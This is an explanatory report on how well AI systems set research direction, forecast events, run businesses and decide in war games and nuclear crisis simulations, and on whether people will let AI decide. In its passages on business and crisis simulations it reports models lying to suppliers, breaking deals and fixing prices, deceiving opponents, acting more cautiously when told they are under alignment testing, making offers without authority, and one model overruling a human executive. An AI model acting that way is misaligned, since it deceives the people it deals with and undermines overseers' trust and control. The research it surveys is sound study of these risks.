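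TASTE scores models on how well they agree with experts. Nobody carried out the 135 proposals, so nobody knows which of them would have led to useful research. An AI with better taste than the experts would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. That possibility is hard to rule out, but it poorly explains the models' low scores, because most of them were close to guessing and at least part of Fable 5's trouble came from a habit it had been told to avoid.

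In the next-step test, the judge can see how the researcher's choice turned out but has to guess how the AI's choice would have gone. This probably favours the AI when the researcher's choice is known to have failed, and the researcher when it worked. The two results may therefore overstate AI's ability to rescue a bad session and understate its ability to improve a good one. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because every model was tested on the same moments with the same kind of judge.

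Anthropic's safety project avoids both problems because the agents' experiments really took place, but it can't separate taste from execution. It also covers only one research problem, which people chose for the agents, so it can't test whether they would notice that a whole team is working on the wrong problem, which can be a researcher's main talent.

We would expect these results if quick feedback matters as much as verifier's law suggests. An agent that runs experiments towards a set goal soon learns which ones helped, while the value of a safety proposal may depend on how AI systems behave years from now. AI would then take over direction-setting gradually, choosing individual experiments long before it could set a year's research programme.

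AI may be able to speed up companies' research a great deal even without excellent research taste. Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. Most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. If people only set the direction, which is a small share of the work, each of them could steer far more research than before.

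The argument holds as long as people can keep up with the choices that agents create for them. Anthropic says its staff already have far more new ideas, projects and tools than the company can pursue. Picking the right few matters more as agents produce more. The models have not shown that they can do this reliably, and neither have the experts, judging by their 53% agreement.

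## How well does AI forecast events and make business decisions?

The best AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people, at least on short-range questions with clear answers. Evidence about business decisions is thinner. It most strongly supports the claim that AI can rank strategies about as well as experts, partly because the forecasting results also support it. The claim that AI advice helps some business owners and harms others rests mainly on one good trial of a 2023 model. The claim that AI can run a business well for months has the least support, since the best-documented attempts are simulations and small shops where people repeatedly intervened.

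### How forecasting contests are scored

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected experts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. He collected predictions he could later check and found that the experts did barely better than chance. Harford (2026) points out in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that forecasts test AI in the same way. Experts and language models can both justify almost any view fluently, but neither can look up an answer that nobody knows yet.

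Forecasters answer with probabilities, so a contest has to reward confidence when it is right and punish it when it is wrong. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs several well-known contests, compares two forecasters on a yes-or-no question with the formula

score = 100 × ln(p ÷ q)

where p is the probability that one forecaster gave to what actually happened, and q is the probability the other gave to it. Suppose the question is whether a rival shipping firm will order new ships by June. An AI says 60% and a professional says 75%. If the rival orders the ships, the AI scores 100 × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75), or −22. If it doesn't, the two had given that outcome 40% and 25%, so the AI scores 100 × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or +47.

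One question is weak evidence of who is the better forecaster, but over many questions the one whose estimates are closer to the true chances scores higher. The AI gains about 5 points per question on average if firms in the rival's position order ships 60% of the time, and loses about 5 if they do so 75% of the time. Forecasters therefore do best by stating the chance they believe.

On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasting test, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always answers 50% scores 50. Harford reports that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models with no special tuning a little over 61. Someone who gave a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't would also score 68.9, so even the best forecasters are closer to guessing than to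 certainty.

### AI against professional forecasters

In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). People took the top two places in the spring cup, and a system from the company Preseen came third. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he wrote a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he works with Preseen.

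A cup is a noisy measure. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, notes that the spring contest had only about fifty questions, and with hundreds of entrants, whoever wins has probably also been lucky. Metaculus gets a steadier comparison by pitting a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots and combining the forecasts within each team. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the professionals' average lead in each round. The right-hand column converts each lead with the scoring formula:

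| Round | Professionals' lead, in points per question | Extra probability they gave to what happened |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 | 12% |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 | 9% |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 | 19% |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | 0.3% |

If the bots gave a 50% chance to an event that later happened, the professionals would typically have given it about 61% in the second quarter of 2025 and 50.13% by the summer of 2026. The summer result is a statistical tie, because if the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

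One team could still be better than the other despite the tie. The spring comparison used 99 questions and had a margin of error of about 3.6 points in either direction, so it could have missed a real lead of two or three points. Professionals also held nine of the top ten individual places in the spring, and four of the ten professionals outscored every bot in the summer.

Most of the bots were much worse than the ten best. A team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points, so only a few carefully built systems match professional forecasters. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude lag the specialised systems by only about six months.

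The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and has several models make forecasts. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final probability. In July the system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which often concern one-off events. AI had already caught up in May on questions about published data series, where processing a lot of numbers helps more.

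The superforecasters in this comparison last gave their answers in 2024, to a different set of questions. The institute adjusts statistically for how hard each set was, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

### Does AI know more than the market?

ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price along with each market question, so a program could do fairly well by repeating that price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that 442 entrants had scored worse than the price they were shown. After correcting for the number of entrants, it found that none had beaten the price by 11 August. The correction is important because, among 527 forecasters with no edge, about 26 would pass an ordinary 5% test by luck.

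The superforecasters' median didn't beat the market price either, so the finding gives no reason to think that people forecast better than AI. But it does make parity less impressive, because a market price already combines the views of many informed people, and a shipping firm deciding whether to leave a market usually has no such price to start from.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever those prices do. Its paper *Not So Fast* describes a US central bank decision on which the superforecasters barely changed their forecast, because the bank itself had given no signal, and turned out to be right. The company has not found AI equal to its forecasters in work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It also cites Metaculus's professional forecasters as leading AI by a "large margin",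 which was fair in mid-2025 but is now out of date. Good Judgment would lose business if AI matched its forecasters, and AI start-ups gain business by saying that it does.

An AI that forecast events better than the market could profit by trading. Alexander met one founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and another who said his was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them. The Kalshi account would have had to double about every two weeks. That is a remarkable record if the system had few chances to get lucky, but founders whose AIs lost money would have had little reason to mention it.

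*I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) reports a test that is closer to business. An AI from the start-up Samaya beat analysts' estimates of quarterly earnings 40 times out of 50. An AI no better than the analysts would do this well about once in 84,000 tries if every result were independent. The results weren't fully independent, since companies that report in the same season share the same economy. Companies also tend to guide analysts towards figures they can beat, so simply guessing slightly higher than the analysts might win more often than not. The test is still encouraging, because AI gets new results to learn from every quarter.

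### What a forecast leaves out

Strategists mostly need conditional forecasts. The shipping firm wants to know whether freight rates will fall, but also how its profits will change if it leaves the market. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI was significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. In November, experts told Alexander that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but they wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person.

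Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a slump and a boom are equally likely, and the firm leaves 80% of the time in a slump but only 20% of the time in a boom. Profits are poor in 90% of slumps and 10% of booms, whatever the firm does. A perfectly accurate forecaster would give a 74% chance of poor profits if the firm leaves and 26% if it stays. Directors who took this as advice would stay, even though leaving has no effect on profits.

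One remedy is to forecast each combination of circumstances separately, so that the firm compares leaving in a slump with staying in a slump. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a team of people to forecast, but an AI could do it with more computing. Alexander says that at least one company tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. To measure how well AI predicts the effects of a decision, the Forecasting Research Institute uses *Freeciv*, a game modelled on *Civilization*, in which researchers can reload a saved game and change a single decision.

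Forecasters may also be least accurate when the world is changing fastest. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, and AI had solved two by the end of November. This single miss proves little, since a 5% event should happen one time in 20, but it fits such forecasters' record of underestimating AI. A firm that asked them how soon AI would change its industry would probably have prepared too late.

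Entrants in a forecasting contest are given the questions, but a shipping firm has to realise for itself that it should ask whether a canal might close. It also has to come up with options to compare. A forecaster asked only about leaving or staying might never suggest selling half the fleet to a local partner. The directors still have to weigh their aims against each other.

Harford thinks the process of forecasting is often as valuable as the number it produces. Scenario planning makes experts and decision makers think through possible futures together, and Tetlock and colleagues have found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. A board that only receives a probability from a machine skips this thinking, and may be less prepared if the less likely outcome occurs.

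### Generating and ranking strategies

Management researchers have tested the wider set of skills more directly, though with older models. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) used material from a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition, and found that language models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. This suggests that AI can propose options as well as forecast their results.

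In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) compared AI rankings of business models with those of human experts. They used 60 business models written by AI in one study and 60 that people had entered in a competition in another. They varied the language model, the role it played and the wording of the request. Individual AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but the combined rankings tended to resemble the experts'.

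Combining evaluations helps because some of the errors cancel out. If one evaluation picks the better of two plans 60% of the time, a majority vote of 11 independent evaluations picks it about 75% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 98%. But evaluations by copies of the same model aren't independent, and no number of votes will remove a bias they all share. A firm could still get useful judgements from an AI whose individual answers are unreliable if it asks many times in different ways.

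Neither study compared the rankings with what the businesses went on to earn. Experts' opinions are a limited standard for judging strategy, as they were in the tests of research taste. The forecasting results partly make up for this because they compare AI's predictions with real outcomes. Together, the two studies and the forecasting results make it likely that AI now ranks business options at least as well as a typical expert, provided the options have already been identified and the results will be known fairly soon.

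### Advice to small firms in Kenya

An AI that can tell which option is better may not be able to improve a business through advice. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI advice helped 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs over five months. Some, chosen at random, received an AI business mentor on WhatsApp that used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The others received a standard business guide.

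On average, the AI mentor had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. Performance improved by a little over 15% among entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well, but fell by about 8% among those who had been struggling. Both groups asked the AI for advice, but the struggling entrepreneurs asked about much harder problems.

The trial's main strength is that it assigned the AI at random and measured what happened to real businesses. The difference between high and low performers is less certain than an overall effect would have been, because each group was smaller than the full sample. GPT-4 was also far weaker than the models of 2026. Better models would probably answer hard questions better, and might warn an owner when a plan was too risky. But the owner would still have to choose what to ask and which advice to follow, and a struggling business has less money to spare for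 a mistake.

### AI as chief executive

A chief executive must make a series of decisions that affect one another. In the *Harvard Business Review* article *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*, Mudassir, Munir and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4o with 344 people in a simulation of the US car industry. The AI did better than the best human players on most measures, but the simulated board dismissed it sooner. It had trouble with sudden shocks, such as a collapse in demand during a pandemic. As in other strategy games, the designers had chosen the aims in advance.

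In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and shops in three cities. Anthropic also added a second AI agent, named Seymour Cash, to act as the shopkeeper's chief executive.

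Cash set sales targets and required its approval for every financial decision. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which lost the shop the full price of the goods.

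Anthropic concluded that Cash wasn't much help and may have been a hindrance. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. For example, both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A manager who makes the same mistakes as the staff adds little protection, so a firm that wants AI to supervise AI may do better with different models or separate checks on the facts.

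### Running a shop for months

The shops improved in the second phase, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of this to ordinary procedures. Before quoting a price, the shopkeeper now had to look up what the product cost and how long delivery would take. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. It could also always see what it had paid for each item, which made it less likely to sell at a loss.

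These changes improved how the shopkeeper carried out decisions much more than how it chose its goals. People still stocked the shelves and delivered the goods, and had to rescue the agents from several bad decisions. When one employee reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, an offer that was below California's minimum wage and that it had no authority to make. Another employee convinced it without evidence that many colleagues had voted on a name for the chief executive, and it ended up announcing that a staff member had won the actual job. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them behave like a friend who wants to be nice.

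Researchers can use simulations to test newer models over longer periods. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test from the company Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent manages stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Each model's score is the average of five runs. When Andon Labs released the test in 2025, it estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, far more than any model earned at the time. The models could keep the business going, but they didn't analyse it well enough to find the best deals.

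In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs ran a simulation in which three models operated competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street for a year. The models could email one another under pseudonyms, and they soon began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5 won with an average final balance of $11,182, or about $31 a day. Competition lowers what any one machine can earn, so this balance isn't directly comparable to the $63,000.

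Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than its rivals, and lied to suppliers. These tactics were effective at earning money over a simulated year. In a real market, suppliers might stop trading with a firm that lied to them, and US law forbids competitors to fix prices even if they honour their agreements. When the score is based on the final balance, such tactics look like good management unless the simulation also includes their consequences.

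The office shopkeeper gave too much away, while the newer model in the simulation exploited almost everyone it dealt with. The two cases differ in too many ways to show that Claude became more ruthless as it became more capable, and a model might treat real suppliers differently from simulated ones. In both cases the agent could manage stock and set prices, but had more trouble with limits that a human manager would take for granted. A year-long trial with real customers that counted all refunds, legal problems and human help would be a much better test of whether AI can run a business.

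## How does AI decide in war games and simulated crises?

Computers mastered several strategy games long before any robot could do ordinary housework. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, in 2016, and its AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of active players of the video war game *StarCraft II* in 2019. These results are weak evidence that AI will take over strategic judgement before labour, because the games provide quick, clear and plentiful feedback, which real strategy lacks. In simulated crises, language models can reason skilfully about an opponent, but their decisions change so much with the rules and wording that the simulations give little reason to trust their judgement in a real crisis.

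### How self-play works

Deep Blue searched about 200 million chess positions a second, guided by rules of thumb that people had written. Later programs learned by self-play, or playing against copies of themselves. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) started with only the rules. For each position, its neural network estimated how promising each legal move was and which side was likely to win. The program used these estimates to explore the most likely continuations, then chose a move. After each game, training moved the network's win estimates closer to the actual result and its initial ratings of moves closer to those produced by the search, so the program then played against a slightly stronger copy of itself.

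AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. Self-play could go this fast because the rules of chess never change, nobody disputes who won, and a lost game wastes only a little computing. Wartime decisions, such as whether to open a second front, meet none of these conditions.

*StarCraft* is more like war because players see only part of the map and act at the same time, though it still has clear rules and a clear winner. AlphaStar learned to play it by imitating recorded human games and then training against a league of versions of itself, some of which specialised in finding the others' weaknesses.

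The board game Diplomacy is closer to politics. Seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves together, and their promises are not binding. Meta's AI Cicero played 40 online games against people in 2022, scored more than twice the average, and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. It had learned from records of human games as well as self-play. A year earlier, Meta researchers had trained an agent by self-play alone for the version without negotiation, and its strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had learned from people. In a game of alliances, unlike in chess, whether a move is good depends on what the other players expect. The same is true of relations between states, so even unlimited self-play might not produce a good diplomat.

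General-purpose language models can also play Diplomacy, with less success. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had various models play France against six copies of a small model. Larger models tended to score higher, but the models made errors 6% to 14% of the time. OpenAI's o3 outscored the Chinese model Kimi K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation but by only 0.65 points with it, and the smaller lead could easily have been luck. The lead may have shrunk because o3's promises to other players held it back.

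### A simulated nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, is the most detailed study of language models in a simulated crisis. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One country had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a larger army and a leader inclined to take risks. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

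Every turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent's honesty, then forecast the opponent's next move. It announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Both sides acted at once, and the side with the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force. A large enough lead in territory ended the game. Otherwise, the side with more territory at the end won.

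Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The 95% figure may be slightly too high, because it seems to include every action at least as severe as a limited nuclear strike, and two of those actions are threats to destroy cities. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal in roughly 650 decisions. The mildest action they took was to return to the pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times.

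| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won | Games with action at or above a tactical strike | Actions that matched the announcement | Forecasts close to the opponent's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 75% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 50% | 51% |

The wins exclude games that a model played against itself. The last two columns use a loose standard for a match. Payne placed the actions on a scale that runs up to 1,000 and counted any forecast within 50 points as a match, but all conventional warfare fits below 100. A forecast of a diplomatic protest would therefore count as a match even if the opponent made a border incursion.

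Claude's deception was the most effective. In minor moves, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which built trust. Once the stakes rose, it usually went further than it had announced. Its opponents could see this in the record of recent turns but didn't adjust. Gemini was unpredictable at every level and described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool. GPT-5.2 was mostly honest and restrained in the open-ended games, so the others learned that they could safely pressure it.

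The models wrote perceptive descriptions of one another, but these didn't always help them predict one another's moves. In one game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's threats rarely led to action and predicted that it would launch an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as limited to military targets.

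Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than any other model's. It went as far as a tactical nuclear strike in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. In one deadline game, the two sides competed for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat, then launched a limited strike and won.

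### What the rules rewarded

Payne's rules explain much of this behaviour. Territory went to whichever side acted more forcefully, so a concession lost territory unless the opponent conceded even more. Deaths didn't affect the score. A model that never conceded was therefore playing the game well, and its refusal is weak evidence of what it would advise a real government.

The last turn was even less realistic. After the deadline in the mineral game, nobody could retaliate, the allies couldn't leave and no one had to govern what was left. Real crises have deadlines too, but actions still have consequences after them. GPT-5.2 may have responded more to the lack of later consequences than to time pressure.

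*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) provides some support for this. Nine models advised a country in the final round of a board game, against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. The instructions said the country's leaders expected to win. With English prompts, GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike in all 30 runs in which its side was far ahead and would have won without one. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched one in that position, so the rules don't fully determine what a model does.

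The deadline games also tended to have more alarming scenarios. In one, the side that hesitated would face total annihilation, and in another, defeat would mean the end of the regime and possibly execution for its leaders. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. The mineral game is the best evidence that deadlines matter on their own, because it had no threat to national survival.

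Another problem is the way Payne simulated accidents. At nuclear levels, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing a model's choice with an action one to three steps more severe. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that accidents could only escalate a crisis, and that they caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Gemini deliberately chose the third. Payne's examples of disastrous misreadings include a game in which Gemini forecast a nuclear threat and then suffered an all-out attack. But GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, which the accident rule turned into an attack. Gemini's forecast was much closer to GPT-5.2's intention than the result suggests.

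In League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), two AI players with nuclear weapons and a border dispute avoided war when they set their own agendas, even after one side received extra tactical weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. This suggests that a model's instructions may matter more than its general tendencies, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. The players could also write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so it isn't clear which difference from Payne's game mattered.

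*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes escalation more to the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. The training data therefore contains far more writing about how to threaten than about how to back down or accept a defeat. This explanation is compatible with League and Dawson's, since an order to win could lead a model to use the coercive strategies in its training data.

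### Winning and judging well

Payne's results also show that a model can play skilfully without showing good judgement. Claude was the best forecaster and won the most games, but when it played itself, the crisis reached nuclear levels by turn 4 and was over by turn 7. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, although one slowly lost a little territory. Payne calls GPT-5.2's behaviour in the open-ended games pathologically passive. That description fits the game's rules, but most governments would much rather lose a strip of land than fight a nuclear war, so a different scoring rule could have made GPT-5.2 the best strategist of the three models.

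GPT-5.2's restraint could also have been poor judgement, if giving way in one crisis invites a worse one. Nobody can settle this from history, because no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war and the crises that ended peacefully can't be rerun with different choices.

### Older studies and newer models

Payne's findings resemble earlier results. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran war games among invented nations and found that most models escalated, often suddenly. Some started arms races, which in rare cases led to the use of nuclear weapons. Jacquelyn Schneider, who co-wrote the study, later said, "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation," according to Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*.

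*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found less nuclear use. It gave eight models 76 expert-written escalation scenarios, with different countries in the leading role. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, though nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22%.

These rates are closer to Payne's than they look, because he counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, almost half of the games would include one. According to the LessWrong post, the most aggressive model in Payne's study chose a tactical strike or a more severe action about 11% of the time. That is still several times the rate Jensen and colleagues found, as we might expect from a game that rewards escalation and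 lets both sides provoke each other.

### How people play the same games

Payne's games had no human players, and Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models', so we can't say whether people would have been more careful under the same rules. League and Dawson note that war games also give human players a strong bias towards action. Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war* describes SIGNAL, an online game that researchers built to test whether adding tailored nuclear weapons to an arsenal makes people more likely to use them. Having models play SIGNAL would allow a more direct comparison between models and people.

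In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had national-security experts and language models play through a conventional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions, and the models could be more aggressive, depending on how the researchers set up the simulation. When the models simulated a discussion within a team, its members agreed far too easily. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices. Real advisers with such different views would argue, and a leader might learn from the argument.

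In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models the same briefings and options as groups of MBA students. The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students about as often as the models did in the second round.

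Part of that fall occurred because the simulation with the highest agreement, a US wildfire, had only one round and so wasn't included in the second-round figures. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions as the crises went on, with the largest increases from Gemini and Claude. The students had only a short briefing and weren't experienced leaders, so a model that disagreed with them wasn't necessarily wrong. The study is stronger evidence that models would be unreliable substitutes for people in a war game than that they would make worse decisions.

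### Testing judgement without a right answer

The US Air Force could score its AI planning tools by checking whether each plan was workable, but there is no such check for whether a country should go to war. Researchers can still test whether a model gives the same advice when the facts stay the same, and several recent models fail.

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, and the average was 20.7. When he added a sentence saying the model was being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. The most important factor for 17 of the models was originally the chance of success, but with the added sentence it was civilian casualties for 12 of them. A model that behaves cautiously in an obvious safety test could therefore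 be considerably more willing to fight when a general consults it. A model may also be more reckless in an obvious game than it would be in real life.

The language a model reasons in also matters. Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an English prompt about the defenceless opponent, in which the model's side was already winning. The model launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral concerns, although the prompt did not. The lower rate may be preferable, but a government could hardly rely on a model whose restraint depends on the language it reasons in.

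Some models also give different answers depending on who would die. In an informal test described in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 runs when the strike would kill Iranians and in none when it would kill Americans. Playing the United States, it struck China in 10 of 12 runs, but playing China, it never struck the United States, so loyalty to its own side doesn't fully explain the difference. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 didn't show the same pattern, so the problem may be fixable.

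A model can give different answers to the same question, even when the wording is unchanged. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser can reasonably be torn between two options, but a leader who asks only once wouldn't know that the next answer might be different. Asking many times would reveal the disagreement, but not which answer was right.

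In *Position*, Matlin (2026) argues that war games that use language models should not influence planning or crisis response without an auditable case that they are safe. Until such a case exists, Matlin would use open-ended games to look for failures in AI advisers. That seems a better use of the games than ranking strategists, because a game can show that an adviser changed its recommendation for a bad reason even when nobody knows the right decision.

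People also change their answers when someone rewords a question, so inconsistency alone doesn't make AI worse than a human adviser. Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting experts' answers to the same scenarios. Researchers could test whether people are more consistent than AI by also asking each expert the same question twice, months apart and with a different country in the leading role.

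## If AI becomes the better strategist, will people let it decide?

People will probably leave many more decisions to AI in practice, but keep the formal right to make the largest ones long after AI could make them better. Competition can force people to hand over decisions that must be made quickly. It puts much less pressure on them to hand over slower ones, such as whether to start a war or leave a market, because leaders can get AI's advice and still decide for themselves. The greater danger is that leaders will come to approve whatever AI proposes.

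### Why the better strategist might not get the final say

A shipping firm's directors could have good reasons not to let an AI decide, even if its advice had been better than their own instincts for ten years.

If a director sells the wrong half of the fleet, shareholders can dismiss them and a court may hold them liable. That prospect encourages care, and nobody can punish an AI in the same way. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) worry in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that military AI systems will contain political choices that commanders can't see, so that nobody answers for them. But accountability doesn't require a human to make the decision. A law could make owners liable for everything their AI does, which would give them a strong reason to choose the AI carefully but might still leave it free to decide.

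Skill doesn't give anyone the right to decide. When Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he consulted ChatGPT, critics replied that they "didn't vote for ChatGPT", even though he had only asked it for advice (The Washington Times, 2025). Many parliaments let unelected central bankers set interest rates, but they choose the bank's aim and can take the power back. They would need to be able to do the same with an AI.

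People also disagree about aims. An AI could be excellent at raising a firm's profits, but that wouldn't entitle it to decide how many port jobs the firm should cut to earn them.

The most serious doubt is whether the AI shares its users' aims at all. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to tell ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Suppose that letting the AI decide would gain the firm $20 million if it is loyal and lose $980 million if it is secretly pursuing something else. The firm should then delegate only if the chance of disloyalty is below

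20 ÷ (20 + 980) = 2%

Greater skill won't necessarily persuade people to let AI decide, because a more capable AI with the wrong aims could do more damage. Even good motives might not reassure people. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude overruled a human executive, perhaps for ethical reasons. The lead researcher still called it "AI out of control", because the AI's motives might be selfish next time.

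Leaders also want to keep their own power, and that desire may protect human authority better than any of these arguments. But it protects only the decisions made at the top. A general who would never give up command might gladly replace staff officers who argue with him with AI, and a firm's owners might do the same to a chief executive who would never give up the job willingly.

### What the rules require

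In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month, the annual US defence act made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decision. Neither text stops AI from detecting an attack or recommending a response. The US-Chinese statement isn't a treaty and doesn't provide for inspections, and a later Congress could change the US policy.

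US policy on other weapons is looser. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve each shot. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the directive exempts some human-supervised defences, such as those protecting a ship from a sudden missile salvo. An officer who sets a mission's limits in advance could therefore satisfy the policy even if the weapon later chose its own targets.

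Company law requires people on the board. In Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, every director must be human. In Britain, at least one must be, and all directors have a duty to exercise independent judgement. Directors may take advice, but they can't approve it without scrutiny. In 1985 Delaware's supreme court held Trans Union's directors liable for agreeing to sell the company after a two-hour meeting, without reading the agreement. A board that approved an AI's plan to leave a market without studying the plan would run a similar risk. The risk is modest, though, because Delaware soon allowed companies to protect directors from paying damages for carelessness.

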